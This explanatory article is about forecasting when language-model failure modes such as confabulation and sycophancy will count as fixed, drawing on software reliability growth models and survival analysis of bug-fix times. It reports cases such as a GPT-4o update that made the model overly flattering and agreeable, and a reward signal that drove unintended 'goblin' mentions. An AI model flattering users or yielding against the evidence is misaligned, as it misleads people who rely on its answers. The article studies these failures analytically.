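# Forecasting How Long Known Failure Modes in Language Models Take to Fix

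## What is a known failure mode, and when does it count as fixed?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The models' familiar defects include stating falsehoods as facts and giving in to users who are wrong. Researchers have described both problems for years, and developers have said publicly when they expect to eliminate them.

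Software engineers have statistical tools for estimating how many bugs remain in an ordinary program and how long the repairs will take. Whether those tools also work for language models depends partly on how developers build the models and partly on what "fixed" means.

### How developers make and change a model

Developers train a language model rather than writing it line by line like an ordinary program. They begin with *pre-training*, in which they run an enormous collection of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that it predicts the text better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

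*Post-training* turns the result into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The company first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

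People use a language model through a larger system built around it. ChatGPT, for example, combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, content filters, web search and a *system prompt*, a standing set of written instructions that accompanies every conversation. A developer who wants to change how a chatbot behaves after release can therefore train a new version of the model, rewrite the instructions or add a tool. Developers can train a new version without starting again from raw text. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and each involved new post-training.

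### Faults, failures and failure modes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms that engineers who study dependable computing use when systems go wrong. A *failure* is an event in which the service a user receives departs from correct service. A *fault* is the defect in the system that causes the failure, and it can lie dormant for years until some input triggers it. A *failure mode* is the form that a failure takes. For language models, the term means a recognisable way in which a model goes wrong repeatedly, across many inputs.

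When a chatbot invents a court case for a lawyer, that is one failure. The failure mode is the tendency to invent citations, and the fault is whatever in the data, the rewards or the weights produces that tendency. An engineer can often point to the faulty line in an ordinary program, but a language model has no such line, and its failure mode may be well known long before anyone can say what the fault is.

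*Confabulation*, which most people call hallucination, is the best-known failure mode. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and includes answers that contradict the user's prompt or the model's own earlier statements. For example, a user might ask who won a village chess tournament in 1931, of which no record survives. The model might reply that Henrik Solberg won with seven points out of nine, though no such person existed. The reply is fluent and specific, and has the same tone as a correct answer. NIST regards such errors as a natural result of predicting likely text, since a plausible name and score are likely text.

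*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or yielding to a user against the evidence or the user's interest. For example, a user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain, and the model correctly answers yes. The user replies that this can't be right, because thin air should make boiling harder. The model apologises and agrees, though the user has given no evidence. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this *response sycophancy* and distinguishes it from *prompt sycophancy*, in which the opening question already contains the mistaken belief and the model goes along with it.

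It is better to keep sycophancy separate from hallucination, although that survey treats it as a form of hallucination. A model can invent a chess champion without being pressured, and it can praise a terrible business plan without saying anything false. Researchers also measure sycophancy in several ways, and the results may not agree.

### Three things that people call a fix

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes as "overly flattering or agreeable". Late that night the company changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then worked on the training itself and released the result with GPT-5 on August 7, a little over three months later.

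These were three different repairs. The new instructions were a *workaround*, a change around the model that hides or reduces a failure without removing its cause. Restoring the old version was a *rollback*. Only the work that went into GPT-5 was *retraining*, which changes the weights to weaken the cause itself. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) makes a similar distinction for confabulation between prevention, which alters the data or the training, and mitigation, which corrects an output after the model produces it.

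The distinction matters because some repairs remove more of the problem than others. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety document, says that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than post-training. The rollback removed only what the April update had added. When GPT-5 came out, the most recent GPT-4o still scored 0.145 on OpenAI's own sycophancy test, where lower is better, while GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052. The test may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. But an early measurement on real conversations also found a large reduction, with sycophancy 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, though not eliminated. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similarly partial fix for a different problem, an update that October that cut unsatisfactory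 responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%.

A less serious case shows how the repairs can happen at different times. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that its models had begun to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The company didn't find this especially alarming, and it found the cause only after the problem had grown much worse in GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot, and a reward signal meant to encourage that style had been favouring metaphors with creatures in them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins.

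OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it had no Nerdy personality. So OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins". A defect recorded as closed in March would have had to be reopened in April.

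How long a fix takes depends on the kind of fix. A developer can change a system prompt in an evening. Withdrawing a feature is also quick, and companies do it often enough that *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a pattern. A rollback takes about a day but requires a better earlier version, so it can fix a defect introduced by last week's update but not confabulation, which earlier versions share. That leaves retraining, for which developers have to find the cause, change the data or the rewards, train the model, check that the change has not broken something else, and release it. If the next model is already in training when they find the cause, the fix may have to wait for the one after.

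A forecast of "time to fix" that mixes these repairs will therefore be badly wrong about some of them. A reasonable guess is days for a workaround and months for a retrained model that is noticeably better. It is harder to forecast when the failure will become rare enough to forget about.

### What "fixed" has to specify

To score a forecast that confabulation "will be fixed by 2028", we need a *resolution criterion*, which is a measurable condition, set in advance, for counting the failure mode as fixed. Ordinary engineering already uses measurable conditions like this. Avižienis and colleagues require a specification to state how frequent and how severe failures may be in a given environment of use. Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi, in *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, define reliability as the probability of fault-free operation over a specified period in a specified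 environment.

For a language model, each part of such a condition can change whether a failure counts as fixed. The choice of inputs, for example, can make the same problem look nearly fixed or barely improved. The GPT-5 system card compares GPT-5's reasoning model with its predecessor, o3. On prompts that call for long, open-ended factual answers, the newer model made less than a fifth as many errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it gave false answers 40% of the time without web access, compared with 46% for o3.

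Whether a failure mode counts as fixed can also depend on whether errors are counted per factual claim or per response. OpenAI reports both. If 1% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has about an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim. The result can also depend on web access. A test with web access measures the whole system, including the search engine, so a good score may be little evidence of how the model performs in the many programs that use it without search.

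A criterion also has to account for *abstention*, which is when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The smaller reasoning model in the GPT-5 family gave false answers to 26% of the SimpleQA questions, against 75% for the model before it. It gave fewer false answers because it left about half of the questions unanswered, while the older model attempted nearly all of them. Its share of correct answers was slightly lower, at 22% against 24%. The change is still an improvement for anyone who would rather hear "I don't know" than a false answer. But a model that never answered anything would never confabulate, so the criterion also needs a minimum rate of correct answers.

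The failure rate is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose a model confabulates in 8% of its answers, and a year of work cuts this to 0.1%. The developer tests both versions on the same 500 questions. The old version fails about 40 times. The new one fails 0.5 times on average, and its chance of answering all 500 without a failure is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The most likely result is therefore a perfect score, which makes the defect look fixed. But at a rate of 0.1%, a billion answers would still include about a million failures. TechRound reported that ChatGPT was already receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025, and at that rate it would give a billion answers in less than ten hours.

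A perfect score on a 500-question test lets the developer say, with the usual 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. A model that fails 0.6% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in twenty attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 questions without a failure. Both bounds assume that the test questions resemble what people really ask.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad output, even when a single attempt would almost always look safe. They then extrapolated from the riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. This method can help developers decide whether to release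 a model, but it only forecasts how that fixed model will behave under heavier use. It doesn't predict how quickly the next model will improve.

Finally, the condition has to hold for some length of time. A criterion that a model only has to meet once will miss a *regression*, which is when a failure returns or gets worse after a later update. For example, the goblins came back in a new model, and the April 2025 update made an existing problem worse.

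Confabulation might count as fixed when ChatGPT's default model, with search off, gives false answers to fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 factual questions that its developer has not seen. The model would also have to answer at least as many correctly as the model before it, and every new default model over the following year would have to meet the same standard. Someone else could reasonably allow search and accept 1%, which would probably give an earlier date for the fix. The right criterion depends on the purpose, since drug doses in a hospital call for a stricter standard than answers in a pub quiz.

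Four kinds of evidence can help forecast when a defect will meet such a condition. Software reliability models are equations that engineers fit to past failures to predict how quickly failures will become rarer. Observed lifetimes show how long comparable weaknesses have lasted, including those still unfixed. Benchmark trends track the scores of successive models on the same test and can be extrapolated with varying confidence. Developers' public estimates draw on knowledge of unreleased work that outsiders lack, but they come from companies with a product to sell.

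## How do software engineers predict when a program will be reliable enough?

A company testing a new program has to decide when to stop. Testers report failures, programmers remove the faults that caused them, and failures usually become rarer. But the company has to sell the program before every fault is found, and it has no way of knowing which fault is the last.

Since the early 1970s, engineers have used equations called *software reliability growth models* to help predict when a program will be reliable enough. *Software Reliability Models* (Critchley, 2013) puts the number of reliability models at more than 200. Most growth models forecast *failure intensity*, the expected number of failures per unit of use or testing time. A team picks a target, such as one failure in two weeks of testing, and uses the model to estimate when the program will reach it. Predicting when a chatbot will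 confabulate in fewer than 0.1% of its answers is a similar problem, although the models' assumptions may not suit a chatbot.

### From a failure log to a forecast

The forecast starts with a log of failures and of how much testing had taken place when each one occurred. Compiling the log takes some judgement. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, describes a trial of the method on four software releases at Tandem Computers, which sold machines to businesses that needed them to run without interruption. Between 30% and 40% of the testers' problem reports were duplicates or did not describe a defect, so Wood left them out. He also counted only defects in the two most serious of Tandem's four severity grades.

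Execution time, the hours that processors spent running the software, was the only measure of the amount of testing that worked. Calendar time and the number of tests gave no credible results. Some of Tandem's test suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while more sophisticated tests took a whole day and were more likely to find a problem.

The engineer then plots the total number of failures so far against testing time. If programmers are removing faults faster than they add them, the line climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The engineer chooses an equation with roughly that shape and adjusts its constants, called *parameters*, to fit the curve to the data, commonly by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between them. The slope of the curve is the failure intensity, so the forecast is the time at which the slope falls to the target. If the line does not flatten, the models may not produce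 a reasonable forecast, as Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) warn in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*.

### Counting the faults that are left

One of the earliest growth models, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, is also the easiest to follow. Suppose that a program starts with N faults, that each is equally likely to cause a failure in any given week, and that programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes one. While the testers wait for failure number i, the failure intensity is

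λ_i = φ(N − (i − 1))

Here λ (lambda) is the failure intensity, i − 1 is the number of faults already removed, and φ (phi) is the amount each remaining fault adds to the intensity. With N = 100 and φ = 0.05 a week, the program starts at 5 failures a week. After 90 repairs, ten faults remain and the intensity is 0.5 a week. The wait for each failure is random, but its average, 1/λ_i, grows from about a day and a half at the start to two weeks after 90 repairs. The average waits for the first 90 failures add up to about 45 weeks.

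Goel and Okumoto turned these steps into a smooth curve in 1979. Let m(t) be the expected number of failures by time t. New failures arrive in proportion to the faults that testers have not yet found, so dm/dt = b(N − m), where b does the same job as φ. Starting from no failures at t = 0, the solution is

m(t) = N(1 − e^(−bt))

where e is about 2.718. The slope of this curve is the failure intensity:

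λ(t) = Nbe^(−bt)

As testing goes on, e^(−bt) shrinks towards zero and the expected total, m(t), approaches N. The actual number of failures varies around m(t) according to a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent random events. For example, when the model predicts 40 failures, a count from about 27 to 53 would be normal.

Both of these models put the highest failure intensity at the very start, and testing often doesn't go like that. Testers need time to learn an unfamiliar program, and their early tests may repeat what the developers have already run. There can also be a delay between detecting a fault and reporting it, which Gokhale and colleagues give as the reason for the *delayed S-shaped* model of 1983:

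m(t) = N(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

λ(t) = Nb²te^(−bt)

The symbols mean the same as before, except that b now covers both detecting a fault and isolating it. The intensity starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/b and then falls. With N = 100 and b = 0.05, the peak comes at week 20, at about 1.8 failures a week. The intensity rises past 0.5 a week during the third week and falls back below it around week 72, so a low failure rate in the third week is a poor reason to stop testing.

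### A model with no last fault

The Musa-Okumoto model of 1984 drops the idea that there is a fixed stock of faults to use up. Faults differ in how often they cause trouble. The worst ones tend to show themselves early, so the first repairs help a lot and later repairs help less. The model represents this by letting each failure and its repair cut the failure intensity by the same proportion:

λ = λ₀e^(−θm)

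In this equation λ₀ is the failure intensity at the start, m is the expected number of failures so far, and θ (theta) is the proportion. If θ = 0.01, each repair lowers the intensity by about 1%. Since λ is also the slope of m, we can solve for both as functions of time:

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1)

λ(t) = λ₀/(λ₀θt + 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm and t is execution time. The logarithm grows more and more slowly but never levels off, so the expected number of failures has no upper limit. A finite program can't literally contain infinitely many faults. Wood points out, however, that the assumption may be good enough in practice, because programmers rewrite the code before anyone has found them all. There is another reason to avoid a fixed total, which is that repairs can introduce new faults.

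### One program, two forecasts

Suppose a program fails 5 times a week when testing begins, and the company will release it once the rate falls to 0.5 failures a week. The testers do the same amount of testing every week, so calendar weeks can serve as the unit of time. One engineer uses the Goel-Okumoto model with N = 100 and b = 0.05 a week. Another uses the Musa-Okumoto model with λ₀ = 5 a week and θ = 0.01.

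Under Goel-Okumoto, every repair lowers the failure rate by 0.05 failures a week, because each fault contributes that much. Under Musa-Okumoto, each repair removes 1% of the current rate, so the first repairs, made when the rate is 5 failures a week, also remove 0.05. Once the rate has fallen to 1 failure a week, a repair under Musa-Okumoto removes only 0.01, compared with 0.05 under Goel-Okumoto.

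We find the release date under Goel-Okumoto by setting 5e^(−0.05t) equal to 0.5. This gives e^(0.05t) = 10, so t = ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 weeks. Under Musa-Okumoto, we set 5/(0.05t + 1) equal to 0.5. This gives 0.05t + 1 = 10, so t = 180 weeks.

| Week | Failures so far, Goel-Okumoto | Failures so far, Musa-Okumoto | Failures per week, Goel-Okumoto | Failures per week, Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
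| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 39.3 | 40.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 63.2 | 69.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 46 | 90.0 | 119.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 180 | 100.0 | 230.3 | 0.0006 | 0.5 |

After ten weeks the two predictions differ by about one failure, while chance alone typically moves the count by about six. At week 20 they differ by six failures, which is still less than the typical random variation of about eight. The early data therefore fit both curves, yet one forecast is nearly four times as long as the other. A real team would be worse off than these two engineers because it would have to estimate N, b and θ from the same few weeks of data.

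A stricter target makes the gap between the two models' predictions much larger. Reaching 0.05 failures a week takes 92 weeks under Goel-Okumoto, because each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes another 46 weeks. Under Musa-Okumoto it takes 1,980 weeks, or about 38 years.

### What the models take for granted

| Model | Total faults or failures | Effect of repairs on failure intensity | Other assumptions |
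|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | A fixed but unknown number of faults | Each repair subtracts the same amount | Faults are independent and equally likely to cause a failure; repair is immediate and perfect |
| Goel-Okumoto | A finite expected number | Intensity is proportional to the expected number of faults left | Failure counts in separate periods are independent and follow a Poisson distribution; repair is immediate and perfect |
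| Delayed S-shaped | A finite expected number | Intensity rises, then falls | Poisson counts; a delay separates detecting a fault from reporting or isolating it |
| Musa-Okumoto | No upper limit on expected failures | Each failure and repair cuts the intensity by the same proportion | Poisson counts; time means execution time |

A forecast of how often a program will fail for customers also depends on an assumption about how they will use it. The *operational profile* is the mix of inputs a system receives in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose 90% of the uses of an accounts program are to look up records and 10% are to export them. Lookups fail once in 1,000 attempts and exports once in 50. The overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 2.9 failures per thousand uses. If testers try the two tasks equally often, they will see 10.5 failures per thousand uses of the same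 program. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reliability as "user-context dependent".

Engineers can correct for this if they know the operational profile, but often they don't. Wood reports that Tandem's customers ran so many different configurations that a profile was difficult to define. Some customers' systems were also too large to reproduce in a laboratory. As programmers fixed the faults that existing tests had found, those tests became less useful for finding others.

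The assumption of perfect repair is easier to relax. Goel and Okumoto also proposed a model of *imperfect debugging*, in which a repair works only some of the time. In the form that Tian (2023) gives in *Software Reliability and Safety*, a set of lecture slides, the Jelinski-Moranda formula becomes

λ_i = φ(N − p(i − 1))

where p is the chance that a repair succeeds. Take the earlier program with N = 100 and φ = 0.05, and let p = 0.9. After 90 attempted repairs, 19 faults remain on average instead of ten, and the failure intensity is 0.95 a week, nearly twice the target. The team needs 100 attempts rather than 90 to reach it.

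This formula covers repairs that fail to remove a fault, but not repairs that create a new one. At Tandem, testers were also less likely to find the new faults, because they usually retested repaired code less thoroughly than they had tested the original. Programmers also often added features during testing. When they add a lot of new code, an engineer can fit separate curves before and after the addition and shift the failure times as if all the code had been there from the beginning. This is manageable for one large addition, but much harder for software that developers update daily or weekly. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) raises this difficulty.

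The failure rate can also jump when the program hasn't changed. If a company doubles its testing team in week 10, the program in our example might go from 3 failures a week to 6 because more people are looking for them. Engineers call such a shift a *change-point*. New equipment or a new testing method can cause one too. Measuring execution time corrects for doing more of the same testing, but not for a change in how the testing is done. A single smooth curve fitted across a change-point averages two different processes, so it may not extrapolate either one correctly.

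Fu, Ryu and Kim (2024), in *MuSRGM*, tried to solve this with a neural network that combines pieces of several growth models. On three data sets, it cut the mean squared prediction error by 41 to 96% compared with other neural versions of growth models. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy in practice, because Fu and colleagues trained on the first 90% of each record and used the last 10% both to choose the best network and to test it. A manager in the middle of a project doesn't yet have that later data.

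Finally, these models treat repairs as immediate, which is convenient but false. They can therefore be used to estimate when failures will become rare, but not how long programmers will take to fix a particular bug. Predicting repair time requires different data.

### How well the models predict

In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013) compared eight models on fifty sets of failure data. Twenty-two sets came from system testing, ten from industrial products already in use, and eighteen from open-source projects such as Apache and GNOME. They fitted the models to the first two thirds of each set and used them to predict the last third.

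They called a model accurate if its typical deviation from the actual curve was below 10%, and correct if its predicted final total was within 10% of the actual total. In both cases they also looked for a close fit to the earlier data. The counts below cover five of the eight models and combine the testing and in-use data as "industrial".

| Model | Accurate, of 32 industrial sets | Correct final total, of 32 industrial sets | Accurate, of 18 open-source sets | Correct final total, of 18 open-source sets |
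|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | 20 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| Inflection S-shaped | 21 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 13 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 7 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Gompertz | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The inflection S-shaped model is another slow-start curve, for programs in which some faults stay hidden until programmers remove others. Gompertz is a general-purpose growth curve that engineers have applied to software. Musa-Okumoto was the best at predicting the final total on industrial data, but it was right only about half the time. On open-source data it was right once in eighteen attempts. Ullah and colleagues' table shows that Gompertz and the inflection model succeeded on fewer than half of the open-source sets, although they write that both models predicted well on all of them. They also found that a close fit to past data did not guarantee a good forecast, so a manager can't just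 trust whichever of the eight models fits best.

In *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) ran a harder test, using only the first half of each failure record to predict the second. They fitted six classical models to each of 60 data sets and kept the one with the closest fit. Its median percentage error on the second half was 15.5%. A neural network trained on artificial failure records generated from classical models had a median error of 11.9%. It was more accurate than the best-fitting classical model on 38 data sets and less accurate on 21.

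An error of 15% is measured against all the failures so far, including those the team already knew about, so the error in the number still to come can be much larger. Suppose testers have found 80 faults and will eventually find 100. If the forecast is 85, the total is 15% too low, but the team will expect five more faults when there are really twenty, a fourfold error in the number they need when deciding whether to release the program.

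Forecasts from earlier in testing can be much worse. In week 7 of testing one Tandem release, Wood fitted the same model twice, measuring testing first in hours and then as a percentage of the planned hours. In theory, this choice should not affect the estimated number of defects. The fits gave estimates of 5,000 and 400, while the correct number was about 100.

The shape of a fitted curve can also mislead. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted a curve to the 30 failures in the first 14 days of an old IBM record. The fitted failure rate rose throughout those two weeks. When Huynh extended the curve to 21 days, the rate peaked at about day 14.6, just after the data ended, and then fell. The curve predicted 19 failures for the third week, tolerably close to the 16 observed. But the peak came from the equation, and the data contained no direct evidence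 of it.

Huynh also tested whether one statistical procedure could recover the true number of such turning points from simulated failure records. In a deliberately difficult group of 200 records, the procedure gave a single definite answer for only 22, and 11 of those were wrong. One procedure's results on difficult records don't give an error rate for growth models in general, but they do suggest caution about announcing that a program has passed its peak.

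### Whether adequate models exist

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on US defence systems, concludes that reliability growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the future reliability of software in development. Its main reason is that repairs sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability doesn't improve steadily. The report favours predictions based on measurable properties of the code, such as how many lines programmers have recently added, changed or deleted.

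Derek Jones, who writes about the evidence behind software engineering, argues in Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* that there is too little data to show that any model consistently predicts better than the others. He says researchers keep fitting slightly altered equations to a few tiny data sets, nearly all from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s. In Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (February 2025), he concluded that a worst-case model is still the best available way to estimate the chance of a fault in an hour of operation, and that the problem may have no solution.

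Jones's deeper objection is that the models predict the next new fault from the timing of past ones, without accounting for how much of the code the tests cover or whether the tests resemble customers' use. The papers rarely discuss either. Managers want testers to find as many faults as possible, which is different from imitating customers. He also notes that the Jelinski-Moranda model doesn't match the available data, although textbooks and papers still discuss it widely because it is simple.

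Jones's complaint about old data is less convincing now. Mičko and colleagues published 88 data sets from open-source projects in 2022, and Ullah and colleagues had already used records from Apache projects released between 2005 and 2011. But no model has proved best on the newer data. In Ullah and colleagues' comparison, the best model for industrial software was among the worst for open-source software, which supports Jones's main point.

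The strongest evidence for the models comes from Tandem. For three software releases, Wood predicted that 33, 33 and 10 defects remained after testing. Customers found 34, 28 and 9 in the first year of use. The simple Goel-Okumoto curve did better than the more complicated models he tried. The forecasts were very close, but Wood had to adjust the data or the technique for each release, including using a special two-stage model for the middle one. He acknowledges that no single method worked for all the releases. Someone who has to make the adjustments before knowing the outcome may forecast less accurately.

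Michael Lyu, who edited a standard handbook on software reliability, defends a more modest use of the models. In remarks that Critchley quotes, he accepts that nobody can guarantee in advance that a model will be accurate for a particular project. But he argues that the results can still help confirm whether a program is ready for release, and that engineers can check for a trend in the failures before they apply a model. The National Academies say that reliability growth models similarly help officials on defence projects plan tests, estimate current reliability and check whether a system is on course to meet its requirements.

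Jones accepts that a model fitted to test data can help a company decide whether more testing is worth the cost. The earlier example shows why this is easier than forecasting a release date. At week 10, Goel-Okumoto predicts about 11 failures over the next four weeks and Musa-Okumoto predicts between 12 and 13. A manager deciding how many programmers to keep on repairs next month can use either number.

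For longer forecasts, Tian suggests running several models and reporting a range from an optimistic model's forecast to a pessimistic one's. In our example, the manager would hear in week 10 that the program should reach its target between week 46 and week 180.

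## How predictable is the time it takes to fix one bug?

Growth models predict how often a whole program will fail, but not when programmers will fix a particular bug. The second question is closer to what people ask about confabulation and sycophancy, because these defects are already known. Researchers study it using *issue trackers*, the databases in which software projects record reported problems and the dates each one was opened and closed.

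Some bugs are still open when researchers collect the data. Leaving them out makes repairs look faster than they are, because the slowest repairs are the most likely to be unfinished. *Underproduction* (2021), a study of 21,902 software packages, includes open bugs because neglected bugs are the risk it examines.

### Including the bugs that are still open

*Survival analysis* is a set of statistical methods for data with unfinished cases. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so their survival times are known only to be longer than the time observed. Statisticians call such cases *right-censored*. An open bug is also right-censored, because its fix time is known only to be longer than the time it has been open.

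Suppose a team has five bugs. It fixed three of them after 2, 5 and 9 weeks, and the other two are still open after 6 and 12 weeks. The three fixed bugs lasted 5.3 weeks on average, but that average excludes a bug that has already lasted more than twice as long.

The *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, which dates from 1958, uses all five. It produces a *survival curve*, S(t), the estimated share of bugs still unfixed at age t:

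S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one bracket for each age, up to t, at which programmers fixed at least one bug. In each bracket, n is the number of bugs still open and under observation just before that age, and d is the number they fixed at that age.

| Age in weeks | Bugs under observation just before | What happens | Multiply by | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | One fix | 4/5 | 0.8 |
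| 5 | 4 | One fix | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 3 | Observation of an open bug ends | – | 0.6 |
| 9 | 2 | One fix | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 1 | Observation of an open bug ends | – | 0.3 |

The 6-week-old bug counts as open at weeks 2 and 5, then drops out of the calculation without counting as fixed. The median lifetime is 9 weeks, the age at which the curve first drops to 0.5 or lower. The curve ends at 0.3 because the data stop at week 12. With only five bugs, all of these estimates are very rough.

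The *hazard rate* is the chance that programmers will fix an open bug in the next unit of time. Our five bugs were open for 34 weeks in total, and programmers fixed three of them, so the average hazard rate is 3/34, or about 9% a week. If the rate stayed constant, the average bug would last 34/3, or about 11.3 weeks, which is more than twice the average for the closed bugs alone.

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that bugs that leave observation have the same prospects of being fixed as those that remain. This would be false if a team deleted the reports it had given up on. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a fix. *FIXME* (2022) studies comments in which programmers admit that their code needs more work. When programmers delete a whole file, the study treats the comments in it as censored rather than fixed, since nobody did the work. By the same logic, withdrawing ChatGPT's Nerdy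 personality would end observation of its goblin references without counting as a fix.

The starting date can be missing too. In *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014), some faults were already present in the first version studied, so their true ages were unknown. The paper therefore recalculates the survival curve with several assumed starting dates.

### Predicting from the bug report

Repair times vary widely. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that programmers fix many faults within a day or a week, while most of the others last much longer, up to months or years. The average can therefore be far from how long any one bug lasts. If nine bugs last a day each and a tenth bug lasts 1,000 days, the average is about 101 days.

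It would help to know in advance which kind of bug one has. In *Better Predictors for Issue Lifetime*, Rees-Jones, Martin and Menzies (2017) tried to predict whether issues in ten open-source projects would close within 1, 7, 14, 30 or 90 days. Each project had between 1,434 and 12,191 issues. Their decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, used at most seven facts available when someone opened the issue, such as the length of the description, the number of issues the same person had recently opened, and the number of changes made to the project in the previous three months.

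The trees worked fairly well when Rees-Jones and colleagues trained them on nine projects and tested them on the tenth. When a tree predicted that an issue would close within a week, it was right 66% of the time. The trees identified 68% of the issues that did close within a week and wrongly flagged 12% of those that did not. For 90 days, the corresponding figures were 78%, 73% and 17%. An earlier method was right in at most 26% of its positive predictions. But the trees identified only 19% of one-day repairs.

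These results are less impressive than they look for two reasons. Very few issues closed between 14 and 90 days, so the questions about 14, 30 and 90 days separate nearly the same two groups. Rees-Jones and colleagues also left out the issues still open, which they describe as a small number. The method is better at recognising a busy or quiet period than a difficult bug, because the most useful inputs were about how busy the project was and hardly any of the trees used the issue's description.

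Trees trained on a project's own history failed completely in several projects, and trees trained on other projects were often better. This is encouraging for anyone with few cases of their own.

Another approach is to predict only the part of the delay that depends on the difficulty of the work. In *Towards an Interpretable Analysis for Estimating the Resolution Time of Software Issues*, Nastos, Diamantopoulos and colleagues (2025) divided an issue's life into the time before anyone starts work, the time spent working on it, and the time between the fix and the formal closure. They predicted the working time for about 29,000 issues in six projects, using four categories: under half a day, half a day to two days, two to five days, and over five days.

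Nastos and colleagues' model chose the right category 50% to 67% of the time, depending on the project. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the most common category occurs. Their example of a confident prediction is for a serious slowdown in a program called Mesos. The model gave a 49% chance that the work would take more than five days, which it did, but also a 33% chance that it would take between half a day and two days. They also split their data at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from issues that came after the ones it was predicting.

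The wait before work starts can be just as unpredictable. Özkan, Heegaard and colleagues (2024), in *Bug Analysis Towards Bug Resolution Time Prediction*, studied ONAP, an open-source system for managing telecommunications networks. For its most urgent bugs, the average wait before someone marked the work in progress was six times the median. Most got attention quickly, but a few waited a very long time.

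### Does it matter who reports the bug?

*Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, a study by Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues at Microsoft, found that bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7 were more likely to get fixed if the people who reported them had better reputations. Experienced testers probably write clearer reports, and colleagues may take them more seriously. Bugs were also more likely to get fixed when the people handling them were on the same team or worked near each other.

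Bhattacharya and Neamtiu, in *Bug-fix Time Prediction Models*, looked for the same effect in 512,474 reports from Firefox, Thunderbird, Seamonkey, Eclipse and Chrome, and concluded that it was absent. They measured reputation as

reputation = F/(O + 1)

where O is the number of bugs a person has opened and F is the number of those that also have a fix. The extra 1 prevents someone with a single successful report from getting a perfect score. Reputation had almost no correlation with the share of a person's bugs that programmers eventually fixed. The highest figure was 0.15, for Chrome.

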